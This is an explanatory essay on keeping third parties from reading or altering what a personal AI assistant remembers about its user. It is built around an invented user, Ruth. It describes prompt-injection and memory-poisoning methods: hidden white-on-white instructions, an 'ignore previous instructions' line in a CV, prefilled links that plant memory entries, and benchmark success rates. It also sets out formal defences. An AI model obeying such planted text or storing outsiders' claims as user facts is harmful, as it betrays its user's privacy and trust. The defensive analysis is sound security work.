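# Keeping third parties out of what a networked AI knows about its user

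## What a personal AI knows and how outsiders can reach it

A personal AI is an assistant, built on a large language model, that keeps information about one person and uses it to answer that person's questions or act for them. It may store the user's diet, budget, children's names and recent decisions. Most such assistants also go online to read web pages, open the user's e-mail and use outside services, which programmers call tools. Other people wrote nearly all the text that comes back. Can an assistant stay connected and still stop other people from reading or changing what it knows about its user?

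The reading that makes an assistant useful also exposes it to outside influence. To recommend hotels, it has to read what hotels publish about themselves, and hotels want to be recommended. An assistant that read only its user's words would shut hotels out, but it could not tell her which rooms are free on Friday.

A third party here is anyone other than the user, including advertisers, strangers who send e-mail, and criminals. The provider, the company that runs the assistant, also counts wherever its interests can differ from the user's.

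### Ruth and the travel company

Ruth, an invented user, has an assistant on her phone that reads her e-mail and searches the web for her. It knows that she is vegetarian, tries to keep a week's holiday under 900 euros, and prefers trains to planes. A travel company that once sold her a weekend in Lisbon wants the assistant to recommend its package tours, most of which involve flying.

The company can try for this honestly, by publishing good offers and sending Ruth the newsletter she signed up for. It can also try dishonestly, without breaking into anything. It can put an instruction on its web page for any AI reading the page to rank the company first, in white text on a white background so that software can read it but Ruth can't see it. Or it can add a line to a booking confirmation stating that Ruth has chosen the company as her regular agency.

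It might also want to know her 900-euro ceiling, because a seller who knows the most a customer will pay has little reason to quote less.

### Where the knowledge sits

The assistant's knowledge base is everything it can draw on when it answers, and it is spread across four places. The user model, which is whatever the system stores or infers about Ruth, is mainly in one of these, the saved memory.

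| Place | What it holds in Ruth's case | How long it lasts | Whose text can end up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training sets | General knowledge: what vegetarians eat, where Lyon is | Until the provider installs a new version | The provider's, and that of everyone who wrote the training text |
| Documents for retrieval | Her e-mail, her files, web pages | As long as the document exists | Anyone who can write to her or publish a page |
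| Saved memory, with the user model | Diet, budget, travel habits | From session to session, until someone deletes it or an update replaces it | Ruth's, and that of anyone whose words the memory software summarises |
| Context window, the text of the current session | The provider's instructions, her question, whatever the assistant has just fetched | One session | All of the above |

Apart from its weights, a model works only from what is in its context window, so a saved memory or an e-mail affects an answer only after the software has copied it there. Providers keep making the window larger. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session, but that nothing in it automatically carries over to the next one. For information to carry over, it has to be kept in saved memory.

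Current products no longer keep the four places clearly separate. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant's memory can draw on past chats, saved entries, the user's standing instructions, files in her library and, depending on her plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. Other people write most of what arrives in an inbox, so when Gmail is connected, their text is among the sources of personalisation even without an attack. The user also sees only part of her own user model, because the summary in her settings may omit details and the list of sources under an answer may leave out some of what shaped it.

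### One fact on its way to an answer

In March Ruth asks for a lentil recipe and mentions that she does not eat meat. The first step is the write, in which the system decides whether to keep this fact. She could explicitly ask it to. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that the user has told ChatGPT to remember, such as dietary preferences, from information that the system picks up from old chats, such as a liking for Thai food that may come up when she asks about lunch. ChatGPT now relies heavily on the second kind. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) describes a background process that goes through past conversations and synthesises the memory from them. In such a design, a program writes most of the user model from what Ruth says in her chats.

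The next stage is storage, in which memory software indexes entries, compresses them, merges those that overlap and deletes some. It also has to keep entries current. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which will be wrong by Sunday unless something revises it. Rewriting entries keeps stale ones from building up, but it also means the system can routinely change what it stores about Ruth without her approving each change.

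When she asks in June where to eat in Lyon, the software retrieves relevant entries. It compares her question with the stored entries by keywords, links between entries, or embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other), and copies the best matches into the context window. ChatGPT does this only when the extra context seems likely to improve the response. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval is not neutral, because it determines which memories the model receives. An outsider who can influence the matching can therefore affect the answer without altering any entry.

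The assistant may then use this fact to search the web for vegetarian restaurants in Lyon rather than for restaurants in Lyon. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT can refine a search with a remembered location or dietary preference. This is sensible behaviour, but it sends part of the user model to an outside service. The search also returns text that restaurants and reviewers wrote, which enters the same context window as the note about Ruth's diet.

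Ruth may have to delete the fact from several places. The saved entry and the chat in which she first mentioned her diet are separate records, and deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the entry. OpenAI advises users to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. The company may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days. A false fact would spread through the same places, and Ruth would have to notice it before she could find and delete each copy.

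### Confidentiality and integrity

Ruth stands to lose two things, which security engineers call confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised reading, so the travel company should not learn her price ceiling unless she chooses to reveal it. Integrity is protection against unauthorised change. It would be violated if the company could make itself her regular agency just by claiming that it is. A third term, availability, means that the information is there when she needs it. A defence that deletes every doubtful entry protects integrity but reduces availability.

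Integrity is harder to define for a memory than for a bank balance, because authorised software constantly alters the entries. Lin and colleagues, several of whom work for the memory-software firm MemTensor, therefore ask whether each write or rewrite preserves the information and authority that a later decision may rely on. An authorised summariser can fail that test. They cite an experiment called PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers then tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. "I'm trying to eat less meat" can become "Ruth is vegetarian" without any attacker, so even an accurate check of who wrote an entry will not catch every error in it.

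In the 1990s, before personal AIs were built on language models, programmers were already writing software that kept a model of its user and adapted to that person, for teaching and for online help in complicated programs. In *Security and Privacy in User Modeling*, Schreck (2003) started from the general security requirements of information systems, usually listed as confidentiality, integrity and availability, and worked out what they require of a store of facts about a person. The motive was practical. Schreck names users' objections as a main obstacle to the spread of such systems, along with, to some extent, the laws on personal data.

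The analysis found a conflict between confidentiality and integrity that still matters. Classical security models tend to serve one or the other. A security model built for confidentiality ranks programs by how secret the information they may handle is, and stops highly cleared programs from writing where less cleared ones can read, to prevent leaks. As a result, the program with the most information about Ruth cannot correct a mistake in the part of her user model that all the other programs consult. A security model built for integrity lets the most reliable programs overwrite the most entries, which makes the information those programs hold less confidential. For user models, Schreck wanted a mixture of the two that could adapt to varying policies.

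His solutions rest on encryption, authentication and authorisation. The last two check who is asking and what they may do, which works well when programs identify themselves and request particular entries. The travel company's web page does neither. The assistant fetches the page for Ruth, with her permissions, and feeds the text to the model.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole input, called the prompt, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Ruth asks about a holiday in August, the sequence might contain the provider's instructions, a few remembered facts, her question and the text of six web pages, in that order. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

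In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is a security problem by comparing it with attacks on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database, which executed them. Parameterised queries fixed this by marking the user's input as data, which the database engine never interprets as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it doesn't separate commands from data as a database does and only predicts the next token from all the text it is given.

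Prompt injection exploits this through outside text containing something that the model treats as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in hers telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. The attack is indirect because she has no access to the recruiter's system. The white-on-white sentence on the travel company's page works the same way. In guidance reported by MeriTalk, the American standards agency NIST similarly explains that attackers exploit the lack of separation between channels, either by typing commands themselves or by tampering with outside sources that influence the model.

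Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data by training models to prioritise instructions over data that looks like instructions, marking outside text as data, and running detectors over it. David C regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that does not make the distinction itself, and thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He bases this view on how the models work and does not offer it as a proof. It applies only to the model, and the ordinary software around it can still block a payment or prevent an entry from being saved, whatever text the model produces. He recommends that designers put more of their effort into that software.

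### Why a saved falsehood outlasts a bad answer

Suppose the trick on the web page works once. Ruth gets a poor recommendation in August, perhaps notices that it involves a flight, and asks again. The bad text was in the context window, so the next session starts without it.

Memory poisoning is worse, because the attacker gets the system to save a false fact or hostile instruction, which later sessions then use like anything else in memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) was published by OWASP, a group that issues security guidance for software developers. Its author, who helped discover one such flaw in the coding assistant Claude Code, argues that agents are vulnerable because of the same retention that makes them useful, and that engineers should scrutinize stored context as they already do credentials.

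An attack can also take effect months after it is planted. The line about Ruth's "regular agency" arrives in April in a genuine booking confirmation, and memory software condenses it into a short note. When she asks about holidays in August, the software retrieves the note and the assistant favours the company. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot connect the planted text to its later effect. A cluster of slightly biased memories may also shift an agent's behaviour well before any one of them sets off a filter. If several agents share a memory store, the contamination can spread between them.

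The April sentence was a false statement about Ruth and contained no instruction, so a filter that looked for commands in her e-mail would not have stopped it. By August the note may not show that the company wrote it, and "Ruth books with this agency" reads much like "Ruth is vegetarian", which she did say.

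## Deciding which outside influence to forbid

By August, the assistant's memory of Ruth holds one note drawn from her own words and another from a travel company's e-mail, and the assistant relies on both equally. The simplest remedy would be to let only Ruth give it information. The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed an adviser that works this way. His exchange with another philosopher, Matthieu Queloz, in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* helps show which outside influences such a rule would stop and which it would miss.

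### An adviser with one intake valve

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang 2025) describes an AI adviser that helps people live by their own values rather than by a creed its makers chose, such as utilitarianism or Stoicism. It uses what it learns about its user to model both who she is and who she would like to be, and it gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose Ruth asks whether to eat a meat dish her host has cooked. The adviser mentions her vegetarianism, and she replies that it no longer matters to her. The adviser's model may have been wrong, she may have changed her mind, or she may be excusing a lapse. Lang wants them to talk it through, which he calls co-reasoning. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the better the reasons the adviser should ask for before it revises its models.

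Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects on political grounds. He starts from the liberalism of fear, the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that a liberal society should prevent the worst evils before it pursues the greatest good. He fears that powerful people will use such advisers to manipulate those who depend on them. Fitting the advice to Ruth's values doesn't protect her from whoever controls the adviser. It may even help to keep unjust conditions in place by presenting them to her as matters for self-improvement.

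Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, says that an adviser built to his plan "should rule out third-party interference". Once a company has paired the adviser with a user, it would take in only what she tells it and the data she gives it, through a "single intake valve". He concedes that outsiders would find it hard to verify that the company had built the adviser this way and had not hidden its own values in it.

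Lang also concedes that the adviser has to keep some of its developers' commitments. Without a position on logic it could not spot a contradiction, and without a theory of how people's values change it could not judge whether Ruth's had. He likens these commitments to Wittgenstein's hinge propositions, which people have to exempt from doubt to have an intelligible conversation, and suggests that companies might disclose them. Even whether the adviser treats one fish supper as a lapse or a change of mind depends partly on the theory its developers picked.

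The two also disagree about how evenly matched the user and the adviser would be. In an example of Queloz's that Lang quotes, a user disowns some value and the adviser replies that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Queloz thinks she may find that hard to resist even if the adviser is wrong. Lang agrees and thinks she should, just as she would if thirty friends and relatives brought her the same evidence or if she found the pattern in her own journals. But this comparison assumes a reliable record. Ruth wrote her own journals, but memory software wrote most of her user model, and one line came from the travel company. If the adviser cites that line against her, its long memory benefits the company. Lang's answer therefore holds only if the memory is already protected.

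Part of the dispute remains even if every entry is accurate. Lang describes how the adviser would behave if its maker followed the plan, while Queloz worries that the maker could depart from it. In republican political theory, one party dominates another if it has a power to interfere that the other cannot control, even if it never uses that power. Restricting the adviser's inputs doesn't remove the maker's power, because the maker can still replace the software, so other means are needed to bind it.

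### What still gets through the valve

In Lang's 2025 article, the adviser can draw on more sources than the image of a valve suggests. Lang writes that it could interview its user and also learn from her social media activity, search history and purchases, or from biometric data from her devices. He favours combining such data with what she says about herself, since people can deceive themselves. Most of his article, though, deals with testimony.

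Other people help shape nearly all of these records. Ruth's purchases include the weekend in Lisbon, which she might not have bought without the travel company's discount. Her search history contains links she clicked because a search engine put them at the top. If she hands all this to the adviser, it arrives "from the user alone" only in the sense that she delivered it. The same would be true of her inbox. A valve that checks who delivers the data would still let through material that other people wrote.

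Outside influence also comes in through Ruth herself. Lang expects this and calls the user "informationally porous", because she keeps exchanging ideas with the world when she is away from the adviser. In the earlier article he points out that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family constantly nudge everyone, and says the adviser should examine the resulting changes as it would any others. This seems right; if Ruth sees a poster of Lisbon and decides to go back, an assistant that discounted her wish because an advertiser had prompted it would be overruling her.

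Lang's adviser already contains outside material before the valve closes, because it begins as an ordinary language model that its developers have trained on text by a great many strangers. The commitments Lang lists in his reply are only a small part of what the adviser brings to its first conversation with Ruth.

The restriction is also too strict for online use. Lang calls his adviser "input-delimited", meaning that it learns of outside events only from its user. That may suit a conversation about what kind of person Ruth wants to be, but she also wants to know which hotels have rooms on Friday. She could copy a hotel's page into the chat, but then the hotel's text, and any instruction hidden in it, would reach the adviser as permitted input.

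The proposed rule thus allows purchase histories and pasted web pages but excludes the weather forecast. A more useful rule would specify which parts of the system outsiders' actions are allowed to affect.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a rule of this form, called noninterference, to address who may read, add, modify or delete information. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains it in terms of security domains, which are parts of a system together with the people who use them. One domain is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees.

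For Ruth's memory the rule can take the form of an equation. Let s be everything the assistant receives, in order, from Ruth and from everyone else. Let s − T be the same sequence with the inputs of some third party T deleted, and let M(s) be the contents of the memory after the assistant has processed s. Noninterference then requires that, for every possible sequence s,

M(s) = M(s − T)

Ruth tells her assistant that she doesn't eat meat and asks whether it will rain in Lyon on Friday. The assistant checks a weather service, answers her, and saves nothing from the forecast.

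| | With the weather service's reply | With that reply deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "I don't eat meat." "Will it rain in Lyon on Friday?" Forecast: rain from noon | "I don't eat meat." "Will it rain in Lyon on Friday?" |
| Memory afterwards | Ruth is vegetarian | Ruth is vegetarian |
| Answer | Yes, from noon | No forecast available |

The memory is the same in both columns, so the weather service has not interfered with it in this case, although the answers differ. If the assistant had instead saved a summary of the whole conversation, including its own reply, the forecast would have entered the memory through the answer, and the equation would fail for both the memory and the answer.

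The equation rules out missing entries as well as added ones. It fails if a web page gets the assistant to delete an old note or ignore something Ruth has just said, or if junk fills the memory until the software discards her budget to make room. It must hold for every possible sequence, including those where a forecast contains a hostile instruction, so a thousand harmless forecasts don't establish it.

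Ruth's own inputs are the same on both sides of the equation, so the rule doesn't forbid persuasion. If she reads the forecast and says, "Then remember that I'm going in June instead", that sentence counts as her own input, although she would not have said it without the forecast. Noninterference therefore prevents outsiders from changing the memory except by influencing what Ruth says.

Most language-model assistants pick their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can save slightly different notes. To apply the rule, a tester has to fix the random choices or compare how often each result occurs. An auditor can find a payment above 900 euros in a single log, but to find interference she also has to know what the memory would have contained without the outsider. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* likewise warns that outlawing certain behaviours is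 not enough to capture security properties. It adds that such properties tend not to survive the usual method of developing a design step by step into a program, so engineers who have proved noninterference for a design still have to check the finished program.

*Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes the policy, which sets the security requirements, from the model, which describes what the system does. Verification shows that the system satisfies the policy. Lang's valve is a policy in this sense, and his concession about companies' compliance concerns verification.

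### Biba's rules for reading and writing

An equation about outcomes doesn't specify how to build a system that satisfies it. Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, had proposed workable rules in a 1977 report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. He gave every program and every piece of data a level of integrity, roughly how far the system should trust it. Under his strict policy, a program may not write to data above its own level, which stops an untrusted program from altering trusted records. It also may not read data below its level, because a trusted program could otherwise pick up bad information and copy it into those records.

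If Ruth's user model has a high level and web pages a low one, the rules forbid any single program from both reading a hotel's page and writing to the user model. An ordinary assistant breaks the rules because it does both with one language model and one context window. To comply, its designers would have to split the work between separate programs.

Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, under which a program may read anything but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Ruth's assistant could begin the session with the right to save entries and lose it on opening the first restaurant page. The drawback is that if she then mentions a nut allergy, the assistant can use the fact in its answer but may not save it. A separate program that has not seen the restaurant page would have to read her sentence and make the entry.

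The levels represent trust, not accuracy. Ruth can be wrong about the date of her own train, and the railway is usually right, but Biba's rules would block the railway's correction and leave her mistake in place.

### Endorsement

An assistant's memory would soon be out of date if outsiders could not affect it. Ruth's dentist moves, the railway changes her departure time, and a friend writes to say he has become a vegan. She wants the assistant to remember all of this, although other people wrote it. Security engineers allow for such cases with endorsement, in which a trusted party, here Ruth, deliberately decides to treat untrusted data as trusted.

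The equation can account for endorsement if the system treats text the user approves as though she had typed it. That text then stays in s − T, while the rest of the third party's inputs are removed. For this to be safe, her approval has to cover the exact words the system will save. If the screen shows "Update your dentist's address?" and the software then saves the whole e-mail, it stores text she never approved.

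A designer can use endorsement to separate influence that Ruth has decided to accept from interference, which bypasses her decision. If an advertisement persuades her and she tells the assistant that she would like to see Lisbon again, she has accepted the influence, however much the company spent on it. If the company's e-mail puts "prefers Lisbon" into the assistant's memory of her while she is asleep, that is interference, even if the statement is true.

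The value of Ruth's decision depends on how the software asks for it. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, discusses nudges, which change what people choose without changing their options. In one of his examples, an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and some stay in only because they never look at the form. The employer could instead leave people out until they opt in, or refuse to let them continue until they have chosen. Software that proposes memory entries has the same choices. If it saves the entry unless Ruth objects, an outsider benefits each time she ignores the message. If it discards the entry unless she accepts, she can lose a useful fact by ignoring the message, but she lets nothing false in.

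Koralus accepts that people don't have the attention to deliberate over every choice, and a user who faces forty requests a day will probably approve them without reading. Ruth could reduce the number with standing endorsements, such as letting the railway update the departure times of trains she has already booked. Each permission should be narrow, so that the railway can change a time but cannot make itself her preferred carrier. It is less certain how strongly the wording of a request sways people. Koralus cites an argument that no evidence that nudges work remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

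Endorsement is weakest when the outsider has already influenced the question. Suppose a hidden instruction on the travel company's page leads the assistant to ask, "Shall I note your usual agency, so that booking is quicker next time?" Ruth says yes. She has endorsed the entry and the equation holds, yet the company got what it wanted. Queloz's worry about unequal partners applies here, because Ruth trusts the assistant's account of her own habits. In a safer design, ordinary software asks for her approval instead of the language model, and shows her the proposed entry word for word with an origin label naming the channel on which it arrived.

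### Four guarantees

Noninterference with endorsement protects the assistant's memory. Ruth also cares about what the assistant does, what it tells her and what it reveals to others, and each of these needs its own requirement.

| Guarantee | Requirement | What a third party can still do | What it costs Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No third party can change stored entries without her endorsement | Affect today's answer | She has to approve useful facts that others send |
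| Action | No third party's data can by itself cause a consequential act, such as a payment | Affect the choice among acts that she has allowed | She has to give clear limits or confirm more often |
| Answer | Third-party data can change what the assistant says only within a stated bound | Supply information within that bound | Fuller answers, and some facts that only one source has |
| Privacy | No third party can learn the user model, except what she chooses to disclose | Learn what she discloses | Some searches fitted to her needs |

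The memory guarantee is the equation for M with Ruth's endorsements counted as her own words. It does not limit what the assistant reads, so the assistant can stay online. But it leaves a good deal unprotected, because a web page could lead the assistant to make a bad recommendation, or to send the whole user model to a stranger, without changing any entry in the memory.

For actions, an equation would be too strict. If Ruth says, "Book me a room in Lyon for Friday, up to 120 euros", and the hotels' data then disappears from the inputs, the assistant can't book anything. What she needs is that every consequential act falls within the set that her own words allow:

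Acts(s) ⊆ Allowed(s − T)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Hotels can compete to be the one the assistant books, and one of them may win by lying about the noise from the street. A page that demands a 500-euro deposit gets nothing, because Ruth's instruction did not allow that payment. An auditor can check this guarantee from a single log, given a clear list of what she allowed. That list is hard to draw up, because an instruction like "Sort out my holiday" allows almost anything or almost nothing, depending on who interprets it, so the assistant has to ask her questions.

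Applied to answers, strict noninterference would require A(s) = A(s − T), where A is the answer the assistant gives. For the weather in Lyon this means

A(question, "rain") = A(question) = A(question, "sun")

The answer has to be the same whether the service forecasts rain or sun, because in both cases it has to match the answer the assistant would give with no forecast. Ruth therefore can't learn anything from it about Friday's weather that the assistant didn't already know, so she gains nothing from the lookup. The same is true of any outside source and any question. A designer who wants online lookup has to let outsiders change the answers and can only choose by how much.

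Sometimes that amount has a clear limit. Suppose five review sites rate a hotel 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.4, and the assistant reports the median, 4.1. If the travel company controls any one site, the reported rating stays between 4.0 and 4.3. If it controls three, it can set the rating to whatever it likes. Taking the median doesn't help when only one source has the fact, and usually only the hotel knows whether it has a room on Friday. It also works better for numbers than for sentences, because there is no agreed measure of how much two paragraphs of travel advice differ. A designer may have to settle for a cruder limit, such as letting a hotel's page affect only what the assistant says about that hotel.

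The privacy guarantee turns noninterference round, so that Ruth's secrets may not affect what the third party sees. Let V be everything T can observe, and let s and s′ be two sequences that differ only in facts about Ruth that she has not disclosed to T. The requirement is

V(s) = V(s′)

The travel company should receive the same requests whether Ruth's spending limit is 900 euros or 1,500. An assistant that asks for packages under 900 euros violates this requirement. One that downloads the full price list and sorts it on her phone meets it, unless it then opens only the offers under 900 euros while the company's server keeps a record. This protection requires larger downloads and makes searches less precise, and Ruth can give some of it up where she sees fit, for example by telling a restaurant that she is vegetarian. The requirement is much harder to meet when T is the provider, because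 the provider normally receives everything she types.

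## Listing the routes in and what attacks have achieved

To keep any of the four guarantees, a designer has to know every route by which other people's words can enter the assistant. Ruth's assistant has at least seven. The table assumes a common design, in which one language model reads everything and memory software writes entries from the conversation record.

| Route | Who controls the text | How it can reach memory |
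|---|---|---|
| Prefilled link, which opens the assistant with a request already typed in | Whoever made the link | The request arrives as though Ruth had typed it, including any request to remember something |
| Web page | Its publisher, and anyone who can post a comment or review there | Ruth asks about the page, or the assistant finds it in a search, and the software saves something from it |
| Document or e-mail | The sender or author, and anyone who can edit a shared file | As for a web page, though some assistants process each new message without waiting for Ruth |
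| Tool result, such as a booking service's reply | The company that runs the service, and anyone whose text it passes on | The reply becomes part of the session record from which the software writes entries |
| Another agent, such as a hotel's booking assistant | Its operator, and anyone who has influenced it | Through its messages, or through a memory that both agents use |
| Memory shared between users, as in an office | Every user with access | One user's entry is available to all the others |
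| Text that someone persuades Ruth to paste | Whoever wrote it | It arrives as her own words |

Prefilled links and pasted text make the noninterference equation hard to apply, because both arrive in the box where Ruth types. If the software counts everything in that box as Ruth's own input, the equation holds even though the travel company has written to her memory. Clicking a link doesn't mean Ruth endorses its text, since she may never have read it. A designer therefore has to treat a prefilled request as the link-maker's text until Ruth approves it. Pasted text is harder to classify, because the software often can't determine whether she copied it from her own notes or from a stranger's website.

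People who have no way to write to a private memory can write to a shared one. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which a user with no special access plants entries in memory just by asking the agent questions. The paper warns that an attacker can get around the obvious remedy, a separate memory for each user, by posing as someone else. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, cite earlier experiments in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, in some cases through a shared memory and in others through the agents' normal messages.

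### Companies that use prefilled links

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were already using prefilled links to promote themselves. A company puts a button on its website that offers visitors an AI summary of the page. When a visitor clicks it, her assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary, followed by a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The visitor gets her summary and has little reason to suspect anything else.

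Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that turned up in e-mail traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Ruth's travel company could do the same by installing a website plugin.

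The study gives good evidence that companies want to plant entries in assistants' memories, but much less evidence of how often this works on real users. It counts attempts, and doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed as a result. The count also leaves out companies whose buttons never appeared in the e-mail Microsoft reviewed. Microsoft did show the attack working on an assistant, which stored an invented website in its memory as a trusted source. But it adds that effectiveness differed between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

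Microsoft also notes that a trusted website may contain text written by strangers. If Ruth's assistant has saved a travel forum as an authoritative source, it may give extra weight to any comment posted there, including one with a hidden instruction.

### How outside text becomes an entry

Outside text lasts beyond the session only if something triggers a write to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

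In the first channel, the agent obeys an explicit instruction that determines what is saved, as when Ruth says, "Remember that I'm vegetarian." The second is a standing policy in the agent's own instructions, such as to keep whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies. The third is compaction, in which software saves a summary of a long or finished conversation to memory. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure that they follow for similar tasks.

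The travel company's line about Ruth's "regular agency" contains no instruction, so it could enter the AI's memory only through the standing policy or compaction. To use either route, an outsider has to make the text look worth keeping. Dash and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to vague policies and partly to summarising software that treats all sources alike. In the designs they describe, nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored.

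They then defined six classes of attack and built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases. Each case gives an agent an everyday task, such as handling e-mail or reading a file, with the attacker's text in the material. When the session ends, a second language model checks whether the agent's memory contains what the attacker wanted. If it does, the agent gets a related question in a new session to test whether the entry affects its response. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

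| What the attacker does | Saved by OpenClaw | Saved by HERMES | Affected a later session, once saved: OpenClaw | Affected a later session, once saved: HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an explicit request to save something in outside text | 18% | 43% | 44% | 86% |
| Ties the request to an ordinary "yes" from the user | 68% | 76% | 14% | 93% |
| Repeats a claim until compaction treats it as important | 45% | 85% | 11% | 70% |
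| States a false fact of a kind the policy says to keep | 8% | 65% | 6% | 42% |
| Invents a record of a past task that went well | 32% | 73% | 12% | 35% |
| Slips an extra step into a task that becomes a procedure | Not applicable | 58% | Not applicable | 62% |

About 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES both entered memory and affected a later session. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results.

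Dash and colleagues attribute this gap to how readily HERMES uses its memory. Its policy saves more, and it starts compacting after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its persistent memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always present. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

The MPBench study concludes that the eager saving and retrieval that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. The experiment supports the claim about poisoning, but MPBench does not measure how much memory improves either agent's work, so the benefit is a reasonable assumption. The two agents also differ in more than their memory settings. A better test would vary how readily one agent saves memories and measure both its performance and its vulnerability to poisoning at each setting.

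The attack triggered by a user's "yes" is another reason to tie each endorsement to an exact entry. Otherwise, Ruth's "yes" to a question about train times might set off a request to save something about a travel company.

### Saving, recalling and acting

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system saves it, recalls it in a later conversation and then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these three stages separately in *Hidden in Memory*, for false memories that lie dormant until a relevant conversation comes up. Their attacker controls only a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read, and has no access to the memory or to the later conversation.

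The researchers hid their text in realistic material from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code. Some of the planted memories concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, while others were meant to affect actions such as handling files. To find effective wording, the researchers had one language model propose versions while another examined the failures and suggested improvements. This produced a template that works with many documents and false memories, so an attacker doesn't have to tailor it to each victim.

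The table gives their results when the assistant's own model decided what to save. The last two columns cover tasks related to the planted memory.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a memory meant to affect actions | Recalled the action memory | Acted on it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 94% | 60% |
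| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 95% | 80% |

Each later rate applies only to attacks that got through the earlier stages, so a high figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a high overall risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the action memories it recalled, but it had saved very few. When Pulipaka and colleagues chained the stages together, the attacker got the intended result in 41 to 74% of related conversations for preferences and beliefs, and in 3 to 66% for actions.

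The attacks rarely worked in conversations unrelated to the planted memory, where the chained success rate was at most 1% for preferences and beliefs and 5% for actions. A false note about Ruth's usual agency would probably go unused when she asks for recipes but be used when she asks about holidays. A month of good answers on other subjects therefore wouldn't show that the AI's memory of her is clean.

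The saving rates depend heavily on the attacker's wording and on the software around the model. An earlier attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, worked in about 4% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 79% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The optimised template worked on GPT-5.5 in nearly 100% of attempts. When a separate program wrote the memories, the template's success rate with false preferences and beliefs fell for every model, to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer planted memories when the researchers presented its documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. A provider can therefore reduce the risk by changing only the software around the model.

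The researchers also tried the attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack carries over to real products, but they don't measure how often a typical attempt would work, because the researchers picked the cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

### Attacks on a memory already in use

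Some laboratory tests begin with an empty memory, but the memory of Ruth's AI would be empty only on the first day. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested how much starting with an empty memory matters for the MINJA attack. Their agent answers questions about patients' records, and the hospital staff share its memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, plants entries that redirect questions about one patient to another patient's file.

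With an empty memory, the agent used the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts when it ran on GPT-4o-mini and in 53% when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers first put six genuine entries in the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 6% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for Llama.

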